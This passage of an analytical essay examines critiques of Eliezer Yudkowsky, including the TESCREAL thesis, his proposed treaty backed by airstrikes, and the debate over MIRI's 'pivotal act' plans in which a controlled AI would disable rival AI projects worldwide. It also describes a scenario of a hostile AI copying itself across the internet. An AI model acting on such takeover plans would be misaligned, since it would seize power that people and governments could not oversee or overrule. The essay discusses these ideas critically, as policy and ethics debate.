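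Reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also brought Yudkowsky's nanotechnology to a general audience, but only as a way for everyone to die. Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas who read a draft before publication, wrote a blog post named after the book. In it he described a scenario in which a hostile AI copies itself across the internet, builds robot factories and releases self-replicating machines that consume the surface of the Earth in hours or days. A large part of him, he wrote, "still screams out" that there must be practical bottlenecks. In 2021, Yudkowsky had imagined people who wanted to save the world using similar machines to melt the GPUs.

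In a discussion on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a participant, apparently the blog's own reviewer, defended the enforcement policy as ordinary arms control. He argued that anyone who rejects it must also reject the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and that other governments could bomb a "tinpot dictator" who tried to get GPUs. This makes the proposal sound far less exotic, but a minor dictator is the easy case, as Iraq and Syria were. On the hard case, China, he argued that the AI race was mostly a story that a few venture capitalists were pushing. He said China was about a year behind the United States, was refusing to import chips that would help it catch up, and planned to copy American advances afterwards. If so, China might have less to lose from a treaty than people assume, but it might still refuse to let foreign inspectors into its data centers.

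### Prophet, crank or cult leader

The writers who called Yudkowsky a prophet pointed to his influence. The Times put "Prophet of Doom" in its headline, and its reporter called him Silicon Valley's version of a doomsday preacher. He had introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who became their first major investor. Sam Altman said Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start OpenAI", and employees of the big AI companies told the reporter that his Harry Potter fan fiction had inspired their careers. An essayist in Arc suggested that the world was increasingly living inside a story Yudkowsky had helped to write. The Spectator's review, *The end is nigh*, began by saying that people who scream that the sky is falling can usually be ignored, "But Eliezer Yudkowsky is not most people."

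All this shows that Yudkowsky is influential, though it is weak evidence that he is right, and his influence is also awkward for him. In the comments under his post, Aaronson argued that by exciting people such as Musk and Google's founders about AI, Yudkowsky may have sped up what he was warning against. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI and might one day deserve a Nobel Peace Prize. Marantz reported that people disagreed about whether Altman was complimenting Yudkowsky or trolling him.

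People who thought Yudkowsky a crank could point to his record. In his Guardian review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Shariatmadari (2025) recalled that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". This is a fair criticism, and it would also have counted against the GPU example, which needs the same technology to work almost perfectly. But Shariatmadari wrote that "you can be overconfident, inconsistent, a serial doom-monger, and still be right", and warned that we all have every incentive to disbelieve the book.

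Other reviewers were less patient. *Consciousness Still Matters*, an essay in The Hinternet, compared Yudkowsky and Soares with Emanuel Swedenborg, the eighteenth-century mystic whom Kant mocked for claiming to see spirits, and noted that they came from the community behind Roko's Basilisk. It argued that much of their case only makes sense if machines become conscious and really want things. Reason's review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, called the book "a daisy chain of thought experiments". The magazine's editors called it "an extreme proposal to effectively outlaw promising AI progress", where "extreme" referred to the ban, not to pivotal acts.

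The charge that Yudkowsky leads a cult has the least support. Watkins called the rationalists, the movement that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing on clear thinking, "an often racist cult". He gave no example of the racism. His evidence for the rest was the company Yudkowsky keeps and one rationalist blogger's calculation that a journalist who had gone without medication for her attention disorder had caused the loss of 54 billion future lives. He also mentioned the "TESCREAL bundle", a label some critics use to group rationalism with several related ideologies. In The Spectator's review, as The Spectator Australia ran it, the reviewer wrote that the Harry Potter story had inspired the activist known as Ziz, whose "extremist rationalist cult" has been accused of leading to murders and suicides. However, many people read the story, and its influence on Ziz does not show that Yudkowsky led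 her group.

General readers who knew none of these people made the same comparison. One commenter on The Argument, an American magazine that reviewed the book, thought the rhetoric had "all the marks of an apocalyptic religious cult" and likened it to the panics over Y2K and the Mayan calendar. He objected in particular to prescriptions "backed by threats of nuclear war" from people with no solid proof. Another reader, who had followed Yudkowsky for about 15 years, had noticed that many people seemed to think Yudkowsky ought to blow up the Empire State Building if he believed what he said. This reader emphatically disagreed, because doing so would mark Yudkowsky as a lunatic and hurt his cause.

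Marantz's reporting is the best evidence on whether the scene is a cult, and it points both ways. He described group houses, homemade rituals in place of Shabbos prayers, and people who had given away their savings because they expected either money or humanity to be gone within a few years. He also found people who criticized Yudkowsky openly, which is unusual in a cult. Grace, Yudkowsky's former employee, told a New Yorker reporter that his way of dwelling on whether others were too stupid to contribute harmed discussion. Clara Collier, who edits Asterisk, which Marantz called the scene's house journal, later panned the book. *More Was Possible*, her review, called it "significantly less coherent" than his earlier writing and full of examples that don't quite make sense.

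### The reviewers who took the book at its word

In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, Kelsey Piper wrote that with a book like this, "the only question that matters" is whether its central claim is true. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, for the national security site Lawfare, treated the matter as open. So did some people who disagreed with the book. *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, in Understanding AI, called Yudkowsky a "rationalist gadfly" but noted that the heads of the leading companies were worried too, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had just put the chance of things going "really really badly" at 25%. A review titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in BJGP Life, the website of a journal for British family doctors, noted that the book closes with a passage by C. S. Lewis about living sensibly under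 the threat of the atomic bomb. One of Grace's guests had read the same passage aloud at a dinner that Marantz attended.

Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explained why Yudkowsky and Soares had been so blunt. The more cautious people who worry about AI think a moderate tone keeps them on good terms with academia, industry and government, while MIRI thinks the public is sick of careful, focus-grouped language and might respond to a plain warning. The Times reporter was unconvinced by much of the argument, but thought Yudkowsky and Soares perhaps deserved credit for "putting their cards on the table".

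Critics could quote the book's policy on data centers because it was in print. Sympathizers often described a milder version. Aaronson wrote that anybody who agreed with even a quarter of the book should want governments to be more cautious. When a reader asked what good the early warnings had done, he recalled that in 2008 he used to ask Yudkowsky's circle what they expected him to do about the danger even if they were right. Now, he wrote, the requests were straightforward and "well within the Overton Window". His examples were more regulation for safety and transparency and more research on alignment, which are his own requests and fall far short of the book's. Most of Aaronson's readers would probably still have seen a treaty that governments enforce with bombs as outside that window.

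Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* reported that the book became a New York Times bestseller "despite many negative reviews". It argued that the reviewers had missed what the authors left out, and that the authors are not really opposed to building superintelligence. On the second point it was at least partly right. Yudkowsky's "God mode" answer on Bankless had included work on alignment, and there would be little reason to do that work if nobody was ever going to build superintelligence. The article also made the much more serious accusation that the two men don't care whether the human species goes extinct.

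## Why did TESCREAL critics treat these proposals as proof?

The accusation that Yudkowsky and Soares don't care whether the human species dies out is part of a larger theory. The philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argue that the people who build advanced AI and the people who fear it mostly share one utopian ideology, which they call TESCREAL. Torres, who uses "they", once belonged to the movement and for about ten years defended longtermism, the view that improving the far future is among the most important things anyone can do. But in December 2019 they wrote on social media that wide acceptance of longtermism would end in catastrophe, and in 2021 they warned in the magazine Aeon that it could be profoundly dangerous.

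Torres later acknowledged that nobody in the movement was calling for violence at that time. Then TIME published Yudkowsky's article, and Torres took its airstrike clause as a prediction come true. But Torres had predicted what an ideology would lead to. If Yudkowsky would have made the same proposal without any hope of utopia, simply because he expects everyone to die, it is much weaker evidence for the theory.

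### What Gebru and Torres argue

TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to improve human bodies and minds. The extropians were a 1990s circle that discussed uploading minds to computers and settling other planets, and cosmists have similar hopes. Singularitarians expect AI to surpass human intelligence and want to help it happen. Rationalism is the movement around Yudkowsky's writing, and effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers.

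Gebru and Torres introduced the acronym in 2023 and published the full argument in April 2024, in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the online journal First Monday. They argue that engineers can test a system built for a specific use but cannot properly test one whose uses nobody has defined, so nobody can show that an AGI is safe. They then ask why so many researchers treat building one as an obvious goal. In the abstract, they answer that much of the motive comes from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century.

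Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarizes the history they give. From Francis Galton onward, the first wave of eugenicists tried to improve the "human stock" by controlling who had children. A second wave began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to make improvements possible within a single generation. Twentieth-century eugenicists also developed transhumanism, which Gebru and Torres see as the link between the old movement and the people now building AGI. They find four things that the seven ideologies share:

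- a common ancestry in eugenics, and many of the same members;
- a belief that the future holds either paradise or apocalypse;
- discriminatory attitudes, including a preoccupation with IQ;
- great influence in the tech industry, with tens of billions of dollars from billionaires behind it.

Gebru and Torres group AI boosters with doomers because both believe AGI could bring paradise or apocalypse. They call the two visions "two sides of the same coin", because the prominent people who warn that AGI could end the world also tend to think the benefits are worth the risk. Gebru and Torres acknowledge that some people work on AGI without accepting any of these ideologies.

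The ancestry is evidence about where the desire for AGI came from, but not about whether AGI would be dangerous or whether a treaty against it is wise. According to *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023), a paper comparing rival camps in AI research, some AI ethics researchers nevertheless use the TESCREAL label to argue that alignment research lacks moral and intellectual legitimacy. They suspect that elites worry about extinction because it is the one harm from AI that would also affect them. This might explain why rich people fund the topic, but they could have that motive and still be right about the risk.

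The harms in Jaiswal's summary are systems nobody can test, environmental damage, exploited workers, and companies that call themselves safety organizations while selling unsafe products. None of these harms involves military force. Torres made the argument about force separately and alone, so a reader could accept the history of the AGI race and still reject the claim that TESCREAL leads to violence.

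### Torres's argument from utopia to force

Torres set out that argument in 2023 in Truthdig's *'Before It's Too Late, Buddy'*. They didn't number the steps, but the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The future could contain a nearly infinite amount of value, because our descendants could colonize space and run computer simulations full of trillions of happy digital people.
2. The right action is whichever one leads to the best total outcome, whatever it requires people to do along the way.
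3. Even a tiny reduction in the chance of losing that future is therefore worth more than the lives of billions of people alive today.
4. A badly made AGI may soon destroy that future.
5. So a true believer will see no limit on what may be done to prevent it.

Torres attributes the third step to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who made a calculation of this kind in 2013. Suppose the future would hold a trillion trillion people. Lowering the risk of losing them by one part in a trillion would save a trillion lives on average, more than a hundred times the number of people now alive. If the expected number of lives saved is the only consideration, this reasoning can justify almost any atrocity.

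The Swedish scholar Olle Häggström, who is broadly sympathetic to longtermism, had already found this alarming. In his book *Here Be Dragons*, he imagined the CIA telling the US president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany was working on a doomsday weapon and had a one-in-a-million chance of success. A president who took Bostrom's calculation literally might decide to kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons. Torres read the passage in 2018, while still a longtermist, and says their first worries date from then.

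The argument is sound as a warning about what people could conclude from these premises. Someone who accepted the first two unconditionally would have no principled reason to stop. But most people who hope for a large future don't accept the second premise unconditionally, and Torres needed evidence that anyone was actually reasoning this way.

### The evidence

Torres began with the TIME article and summarized it better than much of the press had. They kept the treaty and the states as actors, and noted that Yudkowsky wanted conventional rather than nuclear strikes, though Torres asked what difference this makes if a nuclear war follows. They did slightly broaden the condition for strikes, to include countries that "might be developing AGI".

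They then called the proposal "eerily similar" to Häggström's story about Germany, and this comparison is the weakest point in the essay. Häggström's president kills a whole country over a one-in-a-million chance, while Yudkowsky wants to destroy one building because he thinks death from a superintelligence is almost certain. His proposal could still lead to a terrible war. But Häggström's story is disturbing because the odds are so small, and Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on small odds.

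Much stronger evidence came three days after the article, when someone asked Yudkowsky on social media, "How many people are allowed to die to prevent ..." He answered that enough people would have to survive, near enough to one another, to form "a viable reproductive population", with "room to spare" and a lasting supply of food. If they did, he wrote, "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". Torres subtracted 40,000, a conservative estimate of the smallest viable population, from the 8.054 billion people then alive, and concluded that Yudkowsky was arguing that more than eight billion people should be "allowed" to die.

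The arithmetic ignores "room to spare", but the larger problem is the word "arguing". Yudkowsky was asked for a maximum and gave one, which isn't the same as recommending that anyone cause that many deaths. Later in the essay, Torres writes of "a nuclear war that kills more than 8 billion people" as the possible result of the proposal, treating Yudkowsky's upper limit as a forecast.

Still, readers can learn something about Yudkowsky from the maximum he named. He had just asked governments to run some risk of nuclear war, so people were entitled to ask how many lives he would sacrifice, and he answered that he would sacrifice nearly everybody's. He also said a small remnant would be enough because humanity could still reach the stars. Of everything Torres quotes from him, this comes closest to the utopian reasoning that the TESCREAL argument describes.

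Torres also quotes an exchange about the laboratory in Wuhan, China, from which, according to one theory, the COVID-19 virus escaped. Somebody asked Yudkowsky whether he would have supported bombing it in 2019. He put the chance that the laboratory had killed a few million people at about 50%. If he could bomb it secretly, he wrote, "I probably do and then throw up a lot." If people would find out, he thought bombing it would not be worth the damage to his credibility on AGI. He added that he could think of better uses for "the hypothetical time machine".

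Torres treats this as a moment of honesty from a man who otherwise insists that he stays within established norms. In the time-machine scenario, he already knew about the pandemic, which no real bomber could. But the remark still fits badly with his distinction between lawful and unlawful force. The TIME proposal involves states and a treaty, whereas here he imagines acting alone and in secret, and the only reason he gives against doing it openly is his reputation. The remark doesn't support the claim about utopia, though, because he was weighing a bombing against a few million deaths, not against the loss of space colonies.

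The last major item is a set of minutes from an invitation-only AI safety workshop in Berkeley in late 2022, which a whistleblower sent to Torres in February 2023. The FTX Future Fund, the charity of the later disgraced cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, initially paid for the workshop. Under a heading about producing an aligned AI before an unaligned one kills everyone, the minutes record suggestions of lethal violence against AI researchers and companies. At least one ends with "lol". Participants also noted that such acts could be "harmful for AI governance", and that never building AGI would mean losing a lot of potential good.

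Torres writes that it is "not clear how serious the participants were", which is fair. Torres quotes fragments and names no speakers, so a reader can't tell whether one person was making bad jokes or several people were partly serious. The link to Yudkowsky is weak. MIRI wasn't directly involved, though it later employed one of the organizers, and Yudkowsky reportedly came to a party afterwards. Torres partly blames him for making such talk normal, but the workshop took place before the TIME article and the two social media replies, so they can't have inspired it.

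The minutes do record one objection relevant to Torres's theory. Somebody in the room said the world would lose a great deal of value without AGI, so hopes for a grand future were part of the conversation. Torres's theory implies that these hopes should push people toward violence, but here they were a reason against it, because killing everyone who could build AGI would also prevent the future the believers hoped for.

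### Does the airstrike clause need a utopia?

Whether Yudkowsky's proposal relies on the hope of a vast future depends on the odds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country outside the treaty is building a data center, and that bombing it carries a 10% chance of a nuclear war that would kill half of humanity. Suppose also that humanity would have a 1% chance of never recovering from such a war, and that the treaty holds everywhere else. On average, the airstrike would then kill about 400 million of the people now alive.

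| Chance that the data center leads to everyone's death | Average deaths among people now alive if nobody strikes | Counting only people now alive | Counting a vast future as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | About 7.9 billion | Strike | Strike |
| 5% | 400 million | Even | Strike |
| 1% | 80 million | Don't strike | Strike |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | Don't strike | Don't strike |

The last column differs because someone who cares mainly about the future compares the chances of losing it for good. A strike has only a 0.1% chance of causing that loss, so such a person would bomb the data center even at odds of one in a hundred, although doing so would kill far more living people than it saved.

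Yudkowsky is in the top row. At his level of confidence, the strike makes sense even for someone who cares only about people alive today. This would be true even if nuclear retaliation were certain, as in his example of Russia, because a war that kills half of humanity is better than an event that kills everyone. So the clause doesn't depend on a utopian future, since the wish he expressed to the New York Times, that people not die in the immediate future, would be a sufficient motive.

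Yudkowsky's reply about the reproductive population also looks less strange in this light. Someone who was sure that AGI would kill everyone and counted only living people would have to accept any number of deaths short of the whole world. Yudkowsky required enough survivors to carry on the species, so caring about future generations made his limit stricter, though still horrifying.

Torres's worry does apply to the middle rows. A longtermist who puts the risk at 1% might support a bombing that nobody would support if they counted only people alive today. Torres's argument would therefore be stronger against moderate believers who endorsed the airstrike clause than against Yudkowsky, the only supporter of the clause Torres quotes.

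The table also leaves out every reason that isn't about numbers. Many people would refuse to bomb a country that had signed no agreement and attacked nobody, whatever the odds. Yudkowsky sets that objection aside in his proposal, and in that respect Torres is right that he reasons mainly from outcomes, as many governments do when they go to war.

### The stronger evidence that Torres left out

Torres never mentions pivotal acts or melting the GPUs in the Truthdig essay or in *TESCREAL*, the summary of an entry for the Oxford Research Encyclopedia. Jaiswal doesn't mention them in her account of the 2024 paper either. They may appear in the full paper or encyclopedia entry, but they plainly aren't central to the theory.

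This is surprising, because pivotal acts would have suited the theory better than a treaty does. Arbital's billion-year standard for a pivotal act sounds longtermist. Its editors tolerated some collateral damage, and in *AGI Ruin* Yudkowsky was ready to risk more than a billion deaths. In a pivotal act, a small group of builders would also decide for everyone else, without the votes and treaties that make the TIME proposal look like ordinary politics. Torres and Gebru object to AI companies centralizing power, so they would have had reason to criticize this.

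The reason may be that Torres describes AI safety research in terms of the paradise it is ultimately meant to bring about. In their account, researchers assume that an aligned AGI would "immediately grant all our techno-utopian wishes", including immortality, while a misaligned one would kill everyone. This omits the intermediate stage for which Yudkowsky devised the pivotal act. Torres does report that Yudkowsky later gave up on alignment and turned to advocating a ban.

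*Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness in AI safety that builds on Gebru and Torres, comes close to the idea of a pivotal act. It says fear of apocalypse "animates their quest to develop it first", despite some "temporary calls" to stop. The case for a pivotal act begins with the same wish to be first because someone else might destroy the world. But the treaty Yudkowsky proposed was an indefinite ban, and "temporary" fits only the open letter he refused to sign. The writer David Z. Morris, reviewing the 2024 paper in his newsletter, took Gebru and Torres to be arguing that the implications of TESCREAL are "predictably authoritarian". A machine that disables every rival project on Earth would have illustrated this far more vividly than an international agreement.

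An opponent could answer that a pivotal act can be justified without the billion-year standard. The act is meant to stop an AI that would kill everyone within a few years, and most of the people the act would save are already alive. The definition shows how its writers measure importance, but it isn't a premise in Yudkowsky's argument that somebody has to act.

### The accelerationists

Anyone who explains the airstrike clause by TESCREAL also has to explain why some people who share the ideology hate the clause. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen for a while described himself on his Twitter profile as a "TESCREAList", as Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* reported in 2023. Andreessen wants AI developed faster and thinks that people who delay it will be responsible for the deaths of sick and hungry people it could have saved, while Yudkowsky wants it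 stopped.

In *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, a Religion News Service report from May 2026, Torres counts effective accelerationism as part of the TESCREAL bundle even though it isn't in the acronym. Effective accelerationists call for rapid, unregulated AI development and think society is ready for superintelligence soon, while many effective altruists think it isn't. Both want humanity's descendants to spread across the galaxies. "Family disputes can be vicious," Torres told the reporter, because relatives share almost everything else. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, quotes an earlier line of Torres's that the two visions of the future are "more or less identical".

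This is a reasonable description of a family resemblance. Writing in Prospect, Ethan Zuckerman found the TESCREAL concept essential for understanding a debate that otherwise looks "esoteric, if not entirely insane". But people with the same vision can demand either a worldwide halt or no restrictions at all, so the vision doesn't explain why someone demands a halt. The difference comes from their beliefs about whether AI is about to kill everyone. Calling this a disagreement about timing understates it, because one side expects the other's plan to end in human extinction.

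A weaker version of the thesis could survive this. Perhaps a belief in paradise makes people willing to do something extreme, and other beliefs determine what. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, made a similar point to RNS, describing both camps as so confident that they think their view of AI "justifies almost anything". That version is plausible but hard to test, because a call for bombing and a call for deregulation would both confirm it. Under it, the airstrike clause also no longer fulfills a specific prediction.

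The vision may be less widely shared than the critics suggest. In their study of influential definitions of AGI, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2024) found "fractured worldviews", with different accounts of AGI resting on different value judgments. Ozy Brennan, a writer in the rationalist community, told RNS that Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many safety advocates expect it to kill everyone or make people immortal. Someone who expects AI to have only as much effect as the internet did would not think a near-infinite future depends on the next few years.

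### Brennan's reply

Brennan had already written the most detailed reply to Torres, *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, in the magazine Asterisk. In it, Brennan concedes that many people in Silicon Valley share assumptions that outsiders find bizarre, including that human minds aren't special and that intelligent life descended from us should spread to the stars. Brennan compares an outsider who notices this to a medieval peasant who notices that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections and free speech. The label helps confused outsiders see what both sides take for granted.

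They also concede that acting on the conclusions of repugnant thought experiments can be dangerous. Philosophers have always argued about such experiments but mostly ignore the conclusions when they go home, while rationalists and effective altruists are unusual in acting on some of them. They try to stop before an argument leads to genocide, which they call "getting off the crazy train", but Brennan admits that it is hard to name a principled place to get off. That is close to Torres's point. The remaining dispute is whether people do get off.

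Brennan argues that hardly anybody has rebuilt their life around a one-in-a-billion risk. People who work on AI risk generally think that dangerous AI is likely and will come within decades, Brennan says, so the disagreement is factual and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". This is right about Yudkowsky but too strong as a general claim. As the middle rows of the table show, two people who agree that the risk is 1% can reach opposite conclusions about a strike if only one of them gives weight to the far future.

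Brennan argues that almost anything one nuclear power does toward another affects the risk of nuclear war. NATO, for example, helped Ukraine although this might have made a Russian nuclear strike more likely. Brennan calls Yudkowsky's argument "no different" from calculations that policymakers have made since 1945. But NATO sent aid to a country that Russia had invaded, whereas Yudkowsky's alliance would bomb the territory of a nuclear power that had invaded nobody, even if retaliation were certain. Governments have long accepted some risk of nuclear war for the sake of other goals, and Brennan is right that this requires no special ideology. The risk in Yudkowsky's example is still exceptionally large.

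Brennan's sharpest point is that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and Brennan has no idea how anyone would enforce it without the threat of some kind of military force. Yudkowsky mentioned airstrikes for the same reason. Torres could reply that governments can regulate a handful of companies with fines and courts, and use sanctions where those fail. This would work for companies in cooperative countries, but it leaves open what should happen when a powerful country refuses, which is a fair question for any supporter of a global ban.

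The rest of the reply is about Torres's wider views, such as their call "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation". Brennan points out that premature babies and many disabled people survive only because of technology, but allows that Torres may have put it more strongly than they meant. This objection may be a good reason to reject Torres's alternative, but it doesn't address whether Yudkowsky's followers are dangerous.

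Brennan is less convincing when they claim that Torres hasn't shown anybody in the movement doing anything extreme. They list ordinary activities that Torres disapproves of, such as fundraising and advising governments, and they discuss the airstrikes. They don't mention the Berkeley minutes, the reply about the reproductive population or the Wuhan remark, which make up most of the evidence in the Truthdig essay that didn't come from TIME.

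Torres reports anonymous threats, one of which warned that "an EA superhero will break your kneecaps", and quotes Simon Knutsson, another critic of longtermism, who wrote in 2019 that he feared for his safety. Brennan condemns the threats and observes that if even one person in ten thousand thinks they are acceptable, every critic will receive them, as people do for disliking a film. That is a good answer to the anonymous messages but a weaker one to Knutsson, who was describing people he had met. He thought some in these circles were unusually ready to consider killing morally right, in a "principled, dedicated, goal-oriented" way, though this was only his impression and he mentioned no plot.

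### The thesis in 2026

By May 2026 the acronym had spread well beyond the two people who coined it. RNS reported three years of wide coverage, a new documentary, and Epstein's book *Tech Agnostic*, which covers the same ideologies as a kind of religion. Torres, an affiliate scholar at the research institute Data & Society, was preparing the Oxford encyclopedia entry, which presents the framework as a way to criticize the root causes of the AGI race rather than its effects on society.

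Scholars disagree about the TESCREAL thesis. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University who works on AI, told RNS that it is "highly polemical" and ignores many strands in the history of AI that don't fit. He blamed the lack of serious engagement with it on Gebru and Torres, who he said use social media to attack anyone who disagrees. Torres answered that the idea is fairly new, that scholars increasingly use it, and that there is good reason to be upset about a dangerous and powerful movement.

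RNS opened its report with the attack on Altman's home. The attack gave new weight to the 2023 essay's warning that "some lone wolves" might take Yudkowsky's words seriously. According to RNS, the suspect's online writing showed a deep fear that AI would cause human extinction. The report doesn't mention any hope for a posthuman paradise, which Torres's theory would lead readers to look for.

Torres and Brennan also disagree about what counts as extinction. Torres thinks that transhumanists such as Yudkowsky favor human extinction, because they would welcome posthumans replacing our species. Brennan replied that Yudkowsky is "one of the most profoundly anti-death people I have ever met", and that someone who carried on with Brennan's memories and personality in another form might still be Brennan. If Torres is right about this, the dispute over whether Yudkowsky cares if the species survives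 is partly about personal identity, and it wouldn't follow that he is indifferent to whether anyone now alive gets killed.

Torres has meanwhile moved closer to his view of the danger. They told RNS that any attempt to realize the utopia will end in human extinction, and that even in the best case the AGI race leaves our species "sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated". They reject his hopes for the future and his willingness to use force. But anyone who believes AGI is this dangerous and wants a moratorium has to decide, as he did, what governments should do about a country that keeps building it.

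## Were pivotal acts a plan to take over the world?

Some critics object to Yudkowsky's ideas by asking who would be in charge, which requires no theory about utopia. They make two charges. One is domination, the claim that a small group planned to use its AI to impose its will on everybody else. The other is surveillance, the claim that governments could enforce a worldwide ban on advanced AI only by watching all the world's computers. The domination charge comes mostly from forums where people who know MIRI argue about its past, while the surveillance charge comes from writers with a wider audience.

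### MIRI's changing plans

In July 2024 a commenter called interstice wrote on LessWrong, the main forum of the rationalist movement, that until recently MIRI's plan had basically been to "obtain god-like AI and use it to take over the world". The commenter called this a "pivotal act". Another reader called the description "grossly inaccurate" and said that, as they understood it, MIRI had wanted a controllable AI just powerful enough to keep anyone else from building a more dangerous one.

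Eli Tyre, who also took part, thought interstice had described a real plan but given it the wrong date. He divided the history of MIRI (called the Singularity Institute until 2013) into four periods. The right-hand column below adds who would have ended up with the power.

| Period, by Tyre's rough dating | Plan | Who would have held the power |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2004 | Build a self-improving AI as quickly as possible and let it work out what is good | The AI |
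| 2004–2016 | Build an AI with humane values, which outgrows every rival and then improves the whole world | The AI |
| 2016–2021 | Build a limited AI and use it for a pivotal act that stops more dangerous projects | The AI's operators, at least over AI development |
| Since 2021 | Persuade the great powers to ban large training runs, then use biotechnology to produce people clever enough to solve alignment | The governments in the treaty |

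In the second period, the AI was to follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's term for what people would want if they knew more and had longer to think. Tyre expected such an AI to dismantle many of the world's governments, perhaps just by persuading everyone, and to close the factory farms. He thought it wasn't an exaggeration to call this plan "taking over the world". But he didn't want to describe the pivotal act that way, because by then MIRI had switched to looking for the least power that would be enough.

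There is good evidence for the older plan. In a video that went online in 2011, Yudkowsky said that someone had to build a friendly AI and added, "'Someone' is us." By 2013 MIRI had become more cautious. Its director at the time, Luke Muehlhauser, hoped MIRI wouldn't need to build a smarter-than-human AI itself. He wrote that he and Yudkowsky had compromised on a mission statement under which it would do so only "as necessary".

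Interstice therefore used the smaller plan's name for the larger one. This is a serious mistake for anyone trying to find out what a pivotal act was, but it doesn't show that the smaller plan wasn't also a plan to take over the world.

### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who had argued against the older plan since 2004, made the most thorough case against it in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025). He thinks the plan would have been bad even if alignment had turned out to be easy, because MIRI was relying on its own controversial answers to deep questions in moral philosophy. He also argues that a small team could not have been confident that it had found every hidden safety problem, so it would either have refused to switch the AI on, making the plan pointless, or have switched it on recklessly. He also blames the plan for inspiring DeepMind and OpenAI to join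 the race.

His other two objections are political, and would apply even if the people at MIRI had been wise, kind and right about the engineering. If everything else had gone well, a small group would at some point have had the power to alter or destroy the world. Most people would not have trusted MIRI with that power if they had known about it, so MIRI would have had to break widely held moral rules. Dai compared this with the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories want nobody to build superintelligence without strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that it is safe.

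Dai originally wrote that MIRI had planned "to build a Friendly AI to take over the world". He changed this to "a world-altering Friendly AI" after a discussion with Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, and Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher. The milder wording doesn't weaken his argument, since he objects to the power itself.

Citing Dai against pivotal acts requires care, because he told a commenter that his old debate was about the all-powerful friendly AI, not the later plan to "burn all the GPUs". Against the later plan, he would put more weight on the lack of a good task for the AI to perform. He wrote that burning the GPUs wouldn't work because everyone would start building new ones the next day. He also wrote that the real candidate, which Yudkowsky keeps secret, probably has similar problems, and that he didn't know whether he was free to discuss it. This secrecy can only make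 outsiders more suspicious.

Dai's point about new GPUs is a problem for people who defend a pivotal act as brief and limited. After a single act, the race starts again unless somebody keeps the power to stop it, and keeping that power turns the act into a form of permanent rule.

Commenters had raised the same problem in 2024. One imagined an invincible system that would melt any GPU farm above a certain size while leaving all governments in place, and didn't see this as a takeover. Interstice thought the builders would have to stay militarily superior to every state and would end up with something like a feudal arrangement. Another commenter thought the builders would have to take actions that start as terrorism, and might soon need an insurrection because their own government would surely try to seize the system. This commenter considered the plan slightly short of trying to take over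 the world but "pretty world-takeover-adjacent".

That seems about right. The builders wouldn't need to collect taxes, run courts or replace any president. But they would have a veto over one of the most important technologies in the world, and no government could overrule them.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defended the old plan in the comments under Dai's post, though he described his reply as a quarter devil's advocacy. He had understood MIRI's pitch to be that this was a very bad plan and that every other plan was even worse. If so, listing its faults doesn't refute it, and critics have to compare it with an alternative. He expects someone to build a superintelligence eventually. In his view, a large international project would follow a fairer procedure, but it would ignore hidden safety problems, and its key staff would also end up in a position to seize enormous power.

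Byrnes is right that critics should offer a comparison. Dai suggested an alternative, which was to delay AI and meanwhile use cloning or embryo selection to produce more exceptionally able people to work on the problem. Byrnes doubted that this would help, since most of today's geniuses don't work on AI safety and some work on making AI more powerful. Another commenter made a more modest case for going first. He wrote that nobody should build AGI, but that if somebody is going to do it anyway, it might be right for a person with a real solution to get there first. Dai answered that people tend to think of themselves as careful and of others as reckless. This is a strong objection, because every developer in a race can use the same excuse, and it would be most tempting to a team that was wrongly confident in its solution.

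### Did MIRI want the power for itself?

Habryka made a narrower objection, based on about ten years of spending several hours a week with MIRI's researchers. In his experience, the plan was always to make technical progress on alignment, build up a public field of research, and help the people who would make the big decisions to think more clearly. He saw an enormous difference between trying to take over the world and telling people who are going to build very powerful AI anyway what they should do with it, and he wanted those people to have as much legitimacy as possible. He conceded that MIRI had kept most of its research confidential for four or five years, and that he couldn't rule out that during that time it also meant to build such a system.

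Taylor, who had worked at MIRI, recalled conversations there about possible pivotal acts, including melting all the GPUs. When she suggested using AI to earn billions of dollars, somebody told her that it had to be "much bigger than that to fix the game board". She said MIRI had at least advised others to think seriously about using an aligned AI to take over the world, though she didn't claim that it had definitely planned to do so itself. She also said MIRI's confidentiality made it hard to know how much influence it expected to have.

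Taylor's best evidence was a passage about limited AIs on Arbital. It contrasts an AI that does a particular task for its operators with a "sovereign", which acts on its own judgment. The sovereign's builders face temptation mainly while designing it, but a task AI's operators face "ongoing moral hazard" for as long as they use it, because they can always ask it for something else. So when MIRI moved from the sovereign to the pivotal act, it asked for a less powerful AI but left more power in the hands of particular people. On this point, the later plan is more open to the charge of domination than the earlier one.

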